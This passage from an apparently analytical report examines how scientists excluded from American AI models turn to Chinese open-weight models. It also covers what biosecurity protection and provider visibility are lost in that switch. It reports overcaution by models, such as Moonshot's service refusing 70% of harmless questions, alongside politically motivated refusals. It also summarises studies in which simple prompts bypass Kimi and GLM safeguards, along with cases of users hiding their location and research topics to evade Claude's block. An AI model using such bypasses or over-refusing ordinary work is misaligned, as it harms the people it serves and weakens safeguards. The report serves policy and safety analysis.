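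The five cases are also weak evidence about the typical excluded scientist, since Anthropic picked them for being worrying. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. So most of the work in that sample that the regional block was meant to stop was probably harmless. The review doesn't include how many people took part in each effort, or how many similar institutions had turned to other models.

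The report also complicates any count of who uses which model. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in making this claim. If it is right, some scientists who thought they had switched to Kimi were still using the American model that their country was barred from. Nothing suggests that this happened in the Birmingham test, where the models came through OpenRouter. But to be certain which model is answering, a researcher has to run a downloaded copy or use a host they trust.

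### Secrecy or the wish for a better tool

Experts disagree about why these scientists went to so much trouble. In Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who saw the threat report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for the fear that bad actors were secretly using AI to make pathogens. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, though it found a military institution's involvement concerning.

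Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. All the diseases already threaten public health somewhere, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. Armies, including America's, also study infectious diseases to protect their troops. He accepted that the workarounds might reflect a wish for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, but they might equally come from scientists who want the most powerful tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the help that colleagues in America and Europe already had.

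Hiding one's location is weak evidence of whether a scientist's work is harmful or legitimate, because anyone in a blocked region has to do it to use Claude, whether they work on weapons or vaccines. It would be stronger evidence if the scientist were in Boston, where Claude isn't blocked.

Hiding the subject of the work is more suspicious, because a regional block gives nobody a reason to do that. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports for a national research programme. Even this could have an innocent explanation. Researchers may want to keep an idea from rivals before publication, or may reword harmless questions to avoid filters that react to certain topics. Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's earlier publications, the institution's funding and whether the country has an active weapons programme. Anthropic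 has withheld the details outsiders would need to check any of this.

The argument matters a great deal for government policy, and Weber, for example, wants to deny these models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea. It matters less for explaining which models scientists use, because under either explanation the researchers wanted an American model badly enough to break the rules for it. The 30-day review makes Koblentz's second explanation more likely for most of the people involved.

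Anthropic knew of no other AI company that had published cases like these, and no American law required Anthropic to publish them. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for doing so but worried that the effort was voluntary. Without similar reports from OpenAI or Google, it isn't clear whether excluded scientists prefer Claude in particular or use whichever American model they can reach.

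### AlphaFold 3 and the models built to replace it

A restriction on a more specialised biology model led scientists to build their own versions. In May 2024 Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Anyone could download the code for its predecessor, AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3 was at first available only through a website for non-commercial use, with a daily limit on predictions. The website allowed only a short list of small molecules, so scientists couldn't use it to test most possible new drugs.

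The reason was largely commercial, since Isomorphic uses the technology to develop drugs. Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter complaining that they couldn't check or build on the published results. DeepMind then promised to release the code within six months and did so that November. It also made the weights available on request to academics for non-commercial work.

By then other groups had begun to release their own versions. Baidu published HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery followed with Chai-1 in September. ByteDance's Protenix and Boltz-1, from a team at MIT, came out at about the same time as DeepMind's code. Researchers could therefore choose between Chinese and American alternatives within months, and the Chinese ones weren't always more open. Boltz-1 had an MIT licence from the start, so drug companies could use it freely, while Baidu's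 licence ruled out commercial use.

The restriction clearly gave these groups a reason to hurry and drug companies a reason to use the results. But the groups might have built the copies anyway. Baidu had already built its own version of AlphaFold 2, even though AlphaFold 2 was never closed in the same way.

AlphaFold 3 was also much easier to replace than Claude or GPT. DeepMind had described its method in detail in a journal, and the protein structures needed to train a copy are in a public database. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the full methods or training data for their best models, and a copy would cost far more to train. Academic biologists could build a substitute for AlphaFold 3 themselves, but for a general-purpose model they depend on a company releasing its weights.

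There are now many open models of this specialised kind. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude made more than 30 of them run about four times as fast on average in just under four weeks. The company released the faster code for anyone to use, including scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

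## What protection and visibility are lost when a researcher switches

Claude Opus 5.5 refused the Birmingham question about removing human DNA from a patient's sample, and four Chinese models answered it. The question was harmless, so answering it made nobody less safe. But someone with a dangerous question can also switch from Claude to Kimi, where Anthropic's filters don't check the question and its staff can't see it. The safeguards that remain depend largely on whose computers run the new model.

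### Five kinds of protection

Trained refusals are the only usual protection on a closed model that is part of the weights. If developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, anyone who downloads its weights gets that behaviour too.

The other protections need a company to run them. Classifiers run on the provider's servers, and account monitoring tracks what a customer asks over days or weeks, which can reveal a plan that no single question would. A provider that finds something worrying can ban the customer or report them to the authorities. Anthropic, for example, agreed to report malicious activity when the US government lifted its export controls in June 2026.

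Here is what remains of each protection when a researcher moves to an open-weight model:

| Protection | Developer's own service | Third-party host | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, if the host runs the original weights | Yes, until someone changes the weights |
| Classifiers | If the developer runs them | If the host adds them | Only if the laboratory installs its own |
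| Account monitoring | If the developer does it | If the host does it | Only within the laboratory |
| Bans | From that service only | From that host only | None |
| Reports to authorities | Up to the developer and its country's law | Up to the host and its country's law | Only from colleagues or the employer |

Bans are much less effective with open-weight models. A banned Claude user needs a new account to regain access, although the operator of the academic platform in Anthropic's threat report got one within days. With Kimi, a user banned by one host can use the same model through another, and nobody can ban them from a copy on their own machine.

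### One model on two services

How often an open-weight model refuses questions can depend on the service that hosts it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter in front of the model, with K3 on Together, an American host that ran the official weights without one. On Moonshot's service, K3 refused 98% of unsafe questions, but also 70% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. On Together, it refused 86.5% of the unsafe questions and 4% of the harmless ones.

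Agarwal also used WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to 93.1% of them, while 59% were blocked with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without Moonshot's filter, K3 answered 88.9% of the questions correctly.

A virologist tired of Claude's refusals might therefore get even fewer answers from Moonshot's own service and many more from a host like Together. In this audit, the host seems to have mattered more than whether the model was closed or open-weight.

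The comparison has weaknesses. K3 reasoned step by step before answering on Moonshot's service but not on Together, and this difference may have changed what it refused. An empty answer can also have causes other than a filter. And in the Birmingham test, K3 wrote two full reports.

### What the open models refuse on their own

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models, often by running the weights on servers it controls. Its results apply best to downloaded copies and to hosts that add no filter.

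CAISI's newest test of a Kimi model, run with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build attacks on software. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models with their filters switched off for the test. K3 was therefore easier to misuse than a filtered American model, but less capable than the best American models without their filters.

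The two institutes published these results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted version. If Moonshot's filter was active, it must have been far stricter about biology than about hacking.

For biology, the most useful government evidence is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, several American models and other Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The gap with the American models remained when CAISI added published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

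CAISI tested the American models here with the filters that ordinary customers encounter, and the Chinese models without any. That is a fair comparison for someone who moves from Claude to a downloaded copy of GLM. But CAISI didn't test the American models' trained refusals alone, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the filters.

CAISI scored how fully each model answered, not whether the answer was correct, so a confident mistake counted as help. A vaccine laboratory would probably ask some of the same questions, so some of the answers that seem to show a loss of protection are also the help that biologists switch models to get.

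GLM-5.2's refusals in the hacking tests seemed to depend on the user's stated purpose. It refused most of the 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

DeepSeek has had less attention lately. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the best American models, but the published evaluation covers only capability and cost. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models the year before did report security shortcomings. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in CAISI's tests.

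At least one Chinese model is now much better at refusing direct requests for harmful help. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but a simple bypass raised compliance to as much as 99.4%. Such refusals may stop a curious or careless user, but they do little against a determined one.

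Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion about the safeguards meant to stop Z.ai's next model from helping with hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from this comparison.

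All these tests used only prompts, but a laboratory that runs its own copy can remove the refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Most scientists have no reason to remove them. A chemist who downloads GLM to summarise papers will keep whatever refusals came with it and rarely notice them.

How much protection a researcher loses also depends on which closed model they used before. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the safety research group FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no general method of defeating them for less than about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weaker safeguards. A virologist who switches to a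 downloaded Kimi therefore gives up much more protection if they were using Fable than if they were using Gemini.

### Protection built into the training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This protection is in the weights, so it works wherever the model runs. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, removing cyber-related data from training but keeping general coding skills. Removing cyber-related data does not reduce biological risks.

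The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested the idea on biology models that month. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used open model of proteins, for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. ESM-2 learns from protein sequences much as ChatGPT learns from sentences, by predicting missing pieces. Biologists can use it to estimate, for example, which mutations will stop a protein from working.

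The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries.

One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in exactly the measured order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Larger models usually do better, so the team looked at how much the score rose between the smallest model and the largest:

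| Proteins in the test | Trained on all data | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models made only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99% on the others. The filter was therefore effective and selective on average, but its effect varied between viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss in the largest model. They were also the only family for which the team was confident that predictions about mutations had become worse.

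Someone can largely undo the protection by training the model further on the missing viral families, which restored almost all of the lost performance in models of every size. Larger models needed more computing, but the amount was modest even for the largest. The computing estimate doesn't include the work of collecting the sequences, most of which are public.

The team trained each model only once and used a single design, so other protein models could behave differently. Longer training would probably have made the filter more effective. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the second from the first.

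The effects of filtering have lasted longer in ordinary language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on biology topics with potential for misuse from their models' training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as far more than trained refusals can. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data and the skill to use it could also undo this filter cheaply.

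Filtering the training data affects vaccine designers as much as weapon designers, because the developer of a downloadable model can't check who is using it and make exceptions. A virologist who needs good predictions has a legitimate reason to retrain the model on viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who gets the model or the data.

Few specialised biology models have even this much protection. The research group Epoch AI found some kind of safeguard in 95% of leading language models, but in only 1.4% of other AI models for biology. Many scientists use both kinds, so some of the riskiest work may never have been covered by a safeguard.

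### Visibility that moves and visibility that disappears

Suppose a virologist in Boston stops asking Claude about a virus and asks Kimi instead. Her questions go to Moonshot if she uses its app, to Together if she uses Kimi through that host, and to nobody outside her university if the university runs a downloaded copy. Anthropic sees none of these questions. The US government could demand records from Together or the university far more easily than from Moonshot, while the Chinese government could get them far more easily from Moonshot than from the other two.

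If Anthropic is right that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, a few of the researcher's questions might still reach Anthropic, probably without her name.

A provider may receive a question without checking it, and none of the safeguard tests above measured how well providers monitor their accounts. That monitoring could matter more than small differences in refusal rates. The only evidence about it emerged by accident, when Agarwal sent the WMDP-bio questions and related material through OpenAI's API as part of the audit and OpenAI revoked the key for what it called prohibited biological use. Agarwal found no sign that this flag had blocked any answers before the key stopped working.

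OpenAI noticed the pattern, but it was a false alarm and came too late to stop anything. Agarwal mentions no such action by Anthropic, Moonshot or Together, which had received the same questions. They may still have monitored the traffic and decided it was harmless.

Downloaded copies are harder to observe, but some are visible from outside. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys spent 293 days scanning for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for using downloaded models. They found about 175,000 that anyone on the internet could reach, across 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% were in China. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, as TechInformed explains, so the owners must have changed a setting.

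About 23,000 of the 175,000 machines in the scan, or 13%, produced most of the activity. Many of the others may have appeared only briefly, so the total doesn't mean that 175,000 machines were running at once. It also doesn't count scientists or cases of misuse. But the true number of self-hosted systems could be much larger, because the scan can't find a laboratory that kept Ollama's default setting or one that uses a different program.

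A scan can show that a machine offers a model, but not what people ask the model. Even the owner of an exposed machine may not know, because strangers can use it too. Nearly half of the machines were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code, so a stranger might be able to do more than chat.

Some users don't know which model they have. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is "hard to track". People can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers this harder to trace than Huawei equipment, because investigators can find a radio on a tower. The two committees are campaigning against Chinese technology and have a reason to overstate the problem. But renaming a file is easy, and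 a biologist could well be using software built on Qwen without knowing it.

The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding-software company Anysphere for documents and briefings about how they used Chinese models. An AI provider can look for patterns across millions of accounts, but the committees had to question companies one at a time. Sometimes misuse is discovered only after it has caused harm. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

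### What a crackdown on workarounds would change

This hypothetical example illustrates how protection and visibility can change when a closed provider enforces its block. In a country that an American developer doesn't serve, there are 1,000 researchers. At first, 300 use the developer's closed model through a workaround, 400 use open-weight models and 300 use neither. The developer then tightens its checks and cuts off 150 of the workaround users. Of these, 100 switch to open-weight models and 50 stop using AI.

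| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through a workaround | 300 | 150 |
| Open-weight model | 400 | 500 |
| Neither | 300 | 350 |
| Share of AI users covered by the closed model's protections | 43% (300 of 700) | 23% (150 of 650) |

The developer can no longer monitor 150 people, but only 100 of them now use AI without the developer's protections. The other 50 have stopped using AI, so there is no model output to filter. If one of those 50 was planning something dangerous, the crackdown made that person's work harder, though the developer will no longer learn about the plan.

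Whether the other 100 still encounter a filter or remain visible to a company depends on where they go. Suppose 60 use a Chinese developer's own service, 25 use a third-party host and 15 download a copy. The 60 may still encounter a filter, and if Moonshot's service is typical, it could be strict. The 25 have a filter only if their host added one. So 85 remain visible to a company other than the American one, and 15 are visible to no outside company.

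When a researcher switches away from an American developer's model, the loss of visibility may be greater than the loss of protection. In three of Anthropic's five cases of scientists who got around its block, the filters let through all or most of the work. If those scientists had switched to a downloaded model beforehand, they would have got similar help, perhaps of lower quality, but neither Anthropic nor the biosecurity experts who read its report would have known about the research.

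Protection can also exist without visibility, as when a classifier blocks a request and keeps no record of it. A host that filters requests but keeps no logs would give its users more privacy and still stop some misuse.

If a biologist switches only for the tasks that Claude refuses, as Constantinides and Quick advise, Anthropic still sees most of her conversations but can't follow up on the ones it would most want to. If those tasks are 5 requests in 100, Anthropic sees the 95 harmless conversations and her first attempt at the other five. It knows what she wanted, but not whether she got an answer or what she asked next.

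### People the developer never meant to serve

Anthropic or OpenAI could object that they lost nothing in the crackdown, because they never agreed to serve the 300 people with workarounds and meant the block to keep all of them out. By that standard, the 150 remaining users should have been blocked too. Anthropic also based its ownership rule on concerns about espionage and the training of competing models. Those concerns have little to do with biology, so losing sight of a vaccine researcher in Nanjing doesn't count against the rule.

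This is a good defence of the companies, which can't reasonably leave a block unenforced just to see who gets around it. But safeguards against biological weapons exist to protect potential victims. If enforcement moves a dangerous user from a filtered model to an unfiltered one, those people are less safe, whether or not the user had permission to use the filtered model.

The objection does show that the lost visibility was less useful than the figure of 150 suggests. People who work around the restrictions hide their location, and many connect through resellers. A reseller can mix requests from dozens of customers in one account, so the developer may see a worrying question but not know who asked it or what else that person has been doing. The developer can track use much more easily when a university in Boston has its own contract.

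The objection doesn't apply to topic refusals. Anthropic wants the Boston virologist as a customer and designed its monitoring with people like her in mind. If she moves her sensitive questions to a downloaded model, Anthropic can no longer see them. With vetted access, she could ask Claude the same questions under her own name.

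## What China and its AI companies gain by not restricting

When a virologist in Boston takes her refused questions from Claude to Kimi, Anthropic loses some business and some information. Moonshot gains them only if she uses its own service. Here is who gains on each route:

| How she uses the model | Who gets paid | Who receives her questions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer, unless the service is free | The developer |
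| Chinese cloud company, such as Huawei | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| American host, such as Together | The host | The host |
| Downloaded copy on the university's machines | Nobody, apart from whoever sold the hardware | Nobody outside the university |

Under a permissive licence, the hosts in the middle rows owe the developer nothing. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, argues that Chinese companies have several overlapping reasons to give models away, including prestige, pressure on American rivals and sales of cloud computing. Some of these benefits go to the companies and others to the Chinese state.

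### Paying customers

Developers can still sell access to a model after releasing its weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot could keep selling subscriptions and API access after other companies began hosting Kimi K3. But Moonshot has to compete with hosts that use the same weights and didn't pay to train them. Training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million, according to an estimate that Kotasthane and colleagues cite.

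Alibaba is in a better position because it rents out computers, and a company that builds a product on Qwen may well choose to run it on Alibaba's cloud. In the third quarter of 2025, Alibaba's cloud revenue was 34% higher than a year earlier, and the AI-related part had at least doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this growth to developers who build on Qwen. The growth rates can't confirm that, because they don't separate Qwen users from customers running other models, or foreign customers from Chinese ones.

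DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek has supplied Chinese public bodies with models they can run on their own machines, and cites a count of at least 72 local government agencies in China using adapted versions by March 2025. It says the long-term prospects of all these business strategies are uncertain.

In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that releasing the weights would probably be irrational for a company with the leading model, and that laggards were more likely to do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2, and Yang described the decision as a mixture of belief and market strategy. He said openness didn't improve the underlying model but could bring in customers, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2. If he still holds his 2024 view of market leaders,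 Moonshot may stop releasing its best weights once it catches up with American companies.

A shortage of chips may also encourage companies to publish weights. Kyle Chan thinks US chip controls make open release more attractive, because outside hosts then supply the computing power. Kotasthane and colleagues disagree that scarcity is the main reason. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese AI company and also releases the most models, while some smaller companies with fewer chips first tried to keep theirs closed. Alibaba's example shows that a company can have good reasons to publish weights without a shortage. But Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers for K3, so the shortage matters to some companies.

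A free model can also help a Chinese company by hurting its competitors. If Qwen is good enough for a task, OpenAI can't charge much more than the cost of running Qwen, which leaves OpenAI less money to train its next model. This has only partly happened, since many businesses still pay high prices for the newest American models. Chinese competition has also led American companies to publish more weights. In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Scientists who want to download a model can now choose an American one, which reduces China's advantage.

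### Users' data

DeepSeek gets data from scientists who use its free chatbot. The chemist in Bashkortostan who translates his articles with DeepSeek sends the company unpublished research if he uses its own app. DeepSeek could learn from such text what scientists are working on, and might use it to train later models. Stanford HAI warns that the data may be sent to China, where the government or commercial rivals could obtain them.

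Downloaded copies provide no such benefit. A file of weights can't contact anyone by itself. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay told Scientific American that some models might "phone home" with users' data, but the program running the weights would have to send it, and a laboratory can prevent that by disconnecting the machine from the internet. Stanford HAI knows of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system, but notes that past problems with Chinese equipment, such as Hikvision's cameras, keep people suspicious.

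Developers get the most data from people who use their apps instead of running their own copies of the models. Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's popularity in Belarus and Cuba seem to measure this group. Nobody has published figures on how many scientists use Chinese apps and how many run their own copies, so the value of the research data that reaches China is unknown.

### National systems and Huawei's cloud

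Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the basis for its flagship language model, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages. Alibaba can now advertise a respected government customer, and Stanford HAI thinks the decision may bring paying cloud customers from across the region. Access restrictions didn't force the choice, since OpenAI and Google both serve Singapore. Earlier versions of the model used open weights from Meta and Google, so Singapore can presumably switch again when a better model appears.

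Malaysia's plans were much less definite. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI service that would run DeepSeek on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later. The United States had warned the previous week that using those chips anywhere in the world could break its export rules. The United States could pressure Malaysia over the chips, but it had no comparable way to stop Malaysians from downloading DeepSeek.

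Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. It has sold network equipment and data centres in developing countries for years, so it already has customers it can offer a free model to. It can charge them for computing and storage even if DeepSeek earns nothing. A university that keeps its data on Huawei's cloud might find it expensive to leave. But it would be tied to Huawei rather than to DeepSeek, since it could run the same model with another company. Microsoft, for instance, has offered DeepSeek's R1 on its cloud since January 2025.

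Stanford HAI describes the marketing but gives no customer numbers, so it doesn't show whether anyone bought the service. OpenAI also serves South Africa, so this case shows how a Chinese company markets to people who already have a choice.

The models that universities in blocked countries use would be better evidence of what the restrictions do for China, but universities can download a model without telling anyone. A group at Moscow State University has published Russian-language versions of Qwen, and it has also adapted Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. Exclusion from ChatGPT may have made open-weight models more useful to these researchers, but it didn't limit them to Chinese ones. Public examples from Iran, Cuba and Belarus are scarcer, and it's hard to say whether universities there have adopted fewer Chinese models or just published less about them.

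### Diplomacy, standards and goodwill

The Chinese government presents open models as part of a fairer way to share technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and an action plan of July 2025 promote open-source AI and equal rights to develop and use AI. It has also offered African countries shared models and help with computing infrastructure through the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation. Stanford HAI points out that Beijing contrasts these efforts with American export controls and closed models.

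President Xi Jinping went further in July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended in person. He announced an AI cooperation body with 29 countries and promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries. He also called for the prevention of "new historical injustice in AI", as Scientific American reports. If the 29 countries shared the places equally, each would get about 170. That would be useful to a small country's universities, though the benefit to science depends on who gets the places and what the courses teach. A course on using a Chinese company's cloud would benefit that company more than a course on training models of any origin.

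The government didn't plan DeepSeek's success. Stanford HAI found that the company had received little or no direct state support before its V3 model attracted attention in December 2024. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level meeting only after that. Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that worldwide enthusiasm for DeepSeek persuaded Beijing to promote open models rather than restrict them. This explanation seems more plausible than a single strategy behind every release, particularly since the companies compete with one another.

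Influence over technical standards is harder to find. Qwen is the most popular starting point for new versions of open models, so developers of software for adapting models have a strong reason to support it. But many programs that run open-weight models accept requests in the format OpenAI designed for its own API, and DeepSeek's API uses it too. OpenAI set this standard without giving away its best models. There is little public evidence that free models have helped China win arguments in the official bodies that write international standards.

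Goodwill is a more immediate gain, at least among developers. Liang said in 2024 that contributing to open source "earns us respect", and Stanford HAI notes that releasing a model can give a lab credibility with researchers abroad. The Birmingham test gave Constantinides and Quick a practical reason to appreciate the Chinese models. But this goodwill may not extend to the Chinese state, as the government bans on DeepSeek suggest. It also may not last if an American open-weight model answers the same questions as well and as cheaply.

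### What the models refuse to say about China

China could also gain political influence if its models spread its censorship to users abroad. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions that were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place. There were 216 such requests, on 18 subjects such as pension reform and rules for online speech. These are the percentages that the models refused:

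| Models tested in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

For example, Kimi gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The tasks were the same, so general caution can't explain the gap of 62 percentage points between China and the foreign democracies.

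The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 33% of requests that only involved research or writing. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese social media censors allowed much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42% of requests to write something critical that involved no organising. A chemist could use these models for years without encountering such refusals, but they could easily affect a sociologist who wants help with a critique of Chinese pension policy.

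When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the models dodged 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, for instance by giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between China and other countries was also 42 points smaller in Chinese. An English-speaking user usually learns that the model won't help and can try another, whereas a Chinese-speaking user may get a vague answer and not realise why.

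Political refusals, like safety refusals, are present in every copy of a model if the developer trained them into the weights. A model that a university in Cape Town builds on Qwen may keep these refusals, but any filter on Alibaba's servers wouldn't affect it. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate trained refusals from filtering, and their count of refusals includes requests that a provider's filter blocked.

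The two small open-weight models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and the American model Llama, together refused requests about China 14.6 percentage points more often than requests about foreign democracies. If Llama refused both kinds equally often, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B was about 29 points, or about half the gap for the four larger Chinese models. Some of the behaviour would then be in Qwen's weights, and filters on the hosted services might explain why the larger models' gap is wider. But Qwen2.5-7B is also older and much smaller, which could explain the difference too. Sending the same requests to a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6 and to Moonshot's own service would be a much better test.

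The study has other limits. The American models also refused more requests about China, perhaps because organising a protest there is more dangerous, so Chinese law may not explain the Chinese models' entire gap. A separate comparison of political requests with other harmful ones showed no clear difference between the two countries' models. In another test, after rewording, the Chinese models answered about three-quarters of the English political requests they had first refused.

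Users can also retrain a downloaded copy. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 in February 2025, publishing a version trained to answer questions China censors. Stanford HAI reports that people have removed such restrictions fairly easily, and that the risk of censorship doesn't deter many companies. A refusal also differs from propaganda because it doesn't change the user's opinion. Chinese state media can influence models more subtly, wherever they are built, when developers include its articles in the training data. The refusals probably do more to help Chinese developers comply with domestic law than to help Beijing persuade people abroad.

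### China's own restrictions

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, links the controls to concerns about national security and misuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the list includes core technologies of large language models and the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. The ministries also want to ban exports of some technologies for genetically modifying pathogens, so scientists in China could face new limits on sharing biology research with colleagues abroad.

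The proposal would exempt apps and APIs, but installing a language model on computers in another country could require permission if it involved transferring a restricted technology. Open-source exports might qualify for an automatic licence. The proposal also excludes technology that is already public, so a laboratory in Tehran could keep using its current copy of Qwen even if the next version came with conditions. If Beijing applied the rules strictly, more foreign users would have to use Chinese companies' own services, which can charge them and collect their data.

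The state can refuse companies approval, but there is no sign of strict enforcement so far. *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had won state approval for global use of their models. The news came from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and neither company immediately commented. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said AI companies could continue business as usual.

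In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that China would begin to restrict its models gradually, most likely in late 2028. They expected it to wait until a few companies dominated the market and foreign customers depended on them. The proposal appeared ten weeks later, before either condition was clearly met. It is much milder than the restrictions they had in mind, which included releasing the best weights six months late, but the means to impose such restrictions may be in place sooner than they expected.

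### Influence or just a low price

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sees DeepSeek's popularity outside the West as a sign that China is winning there. On this view, people who learn to use AI through a Chinese product will keep buying Chinese products, and their governments will listen more to Beijing. Microsoft sells a rival product, but the concern has some basis, because a country that relied on Huawei for its data centres, DeepSeek for its models and Chinese courses for its engineers would find it hard to replace all three.

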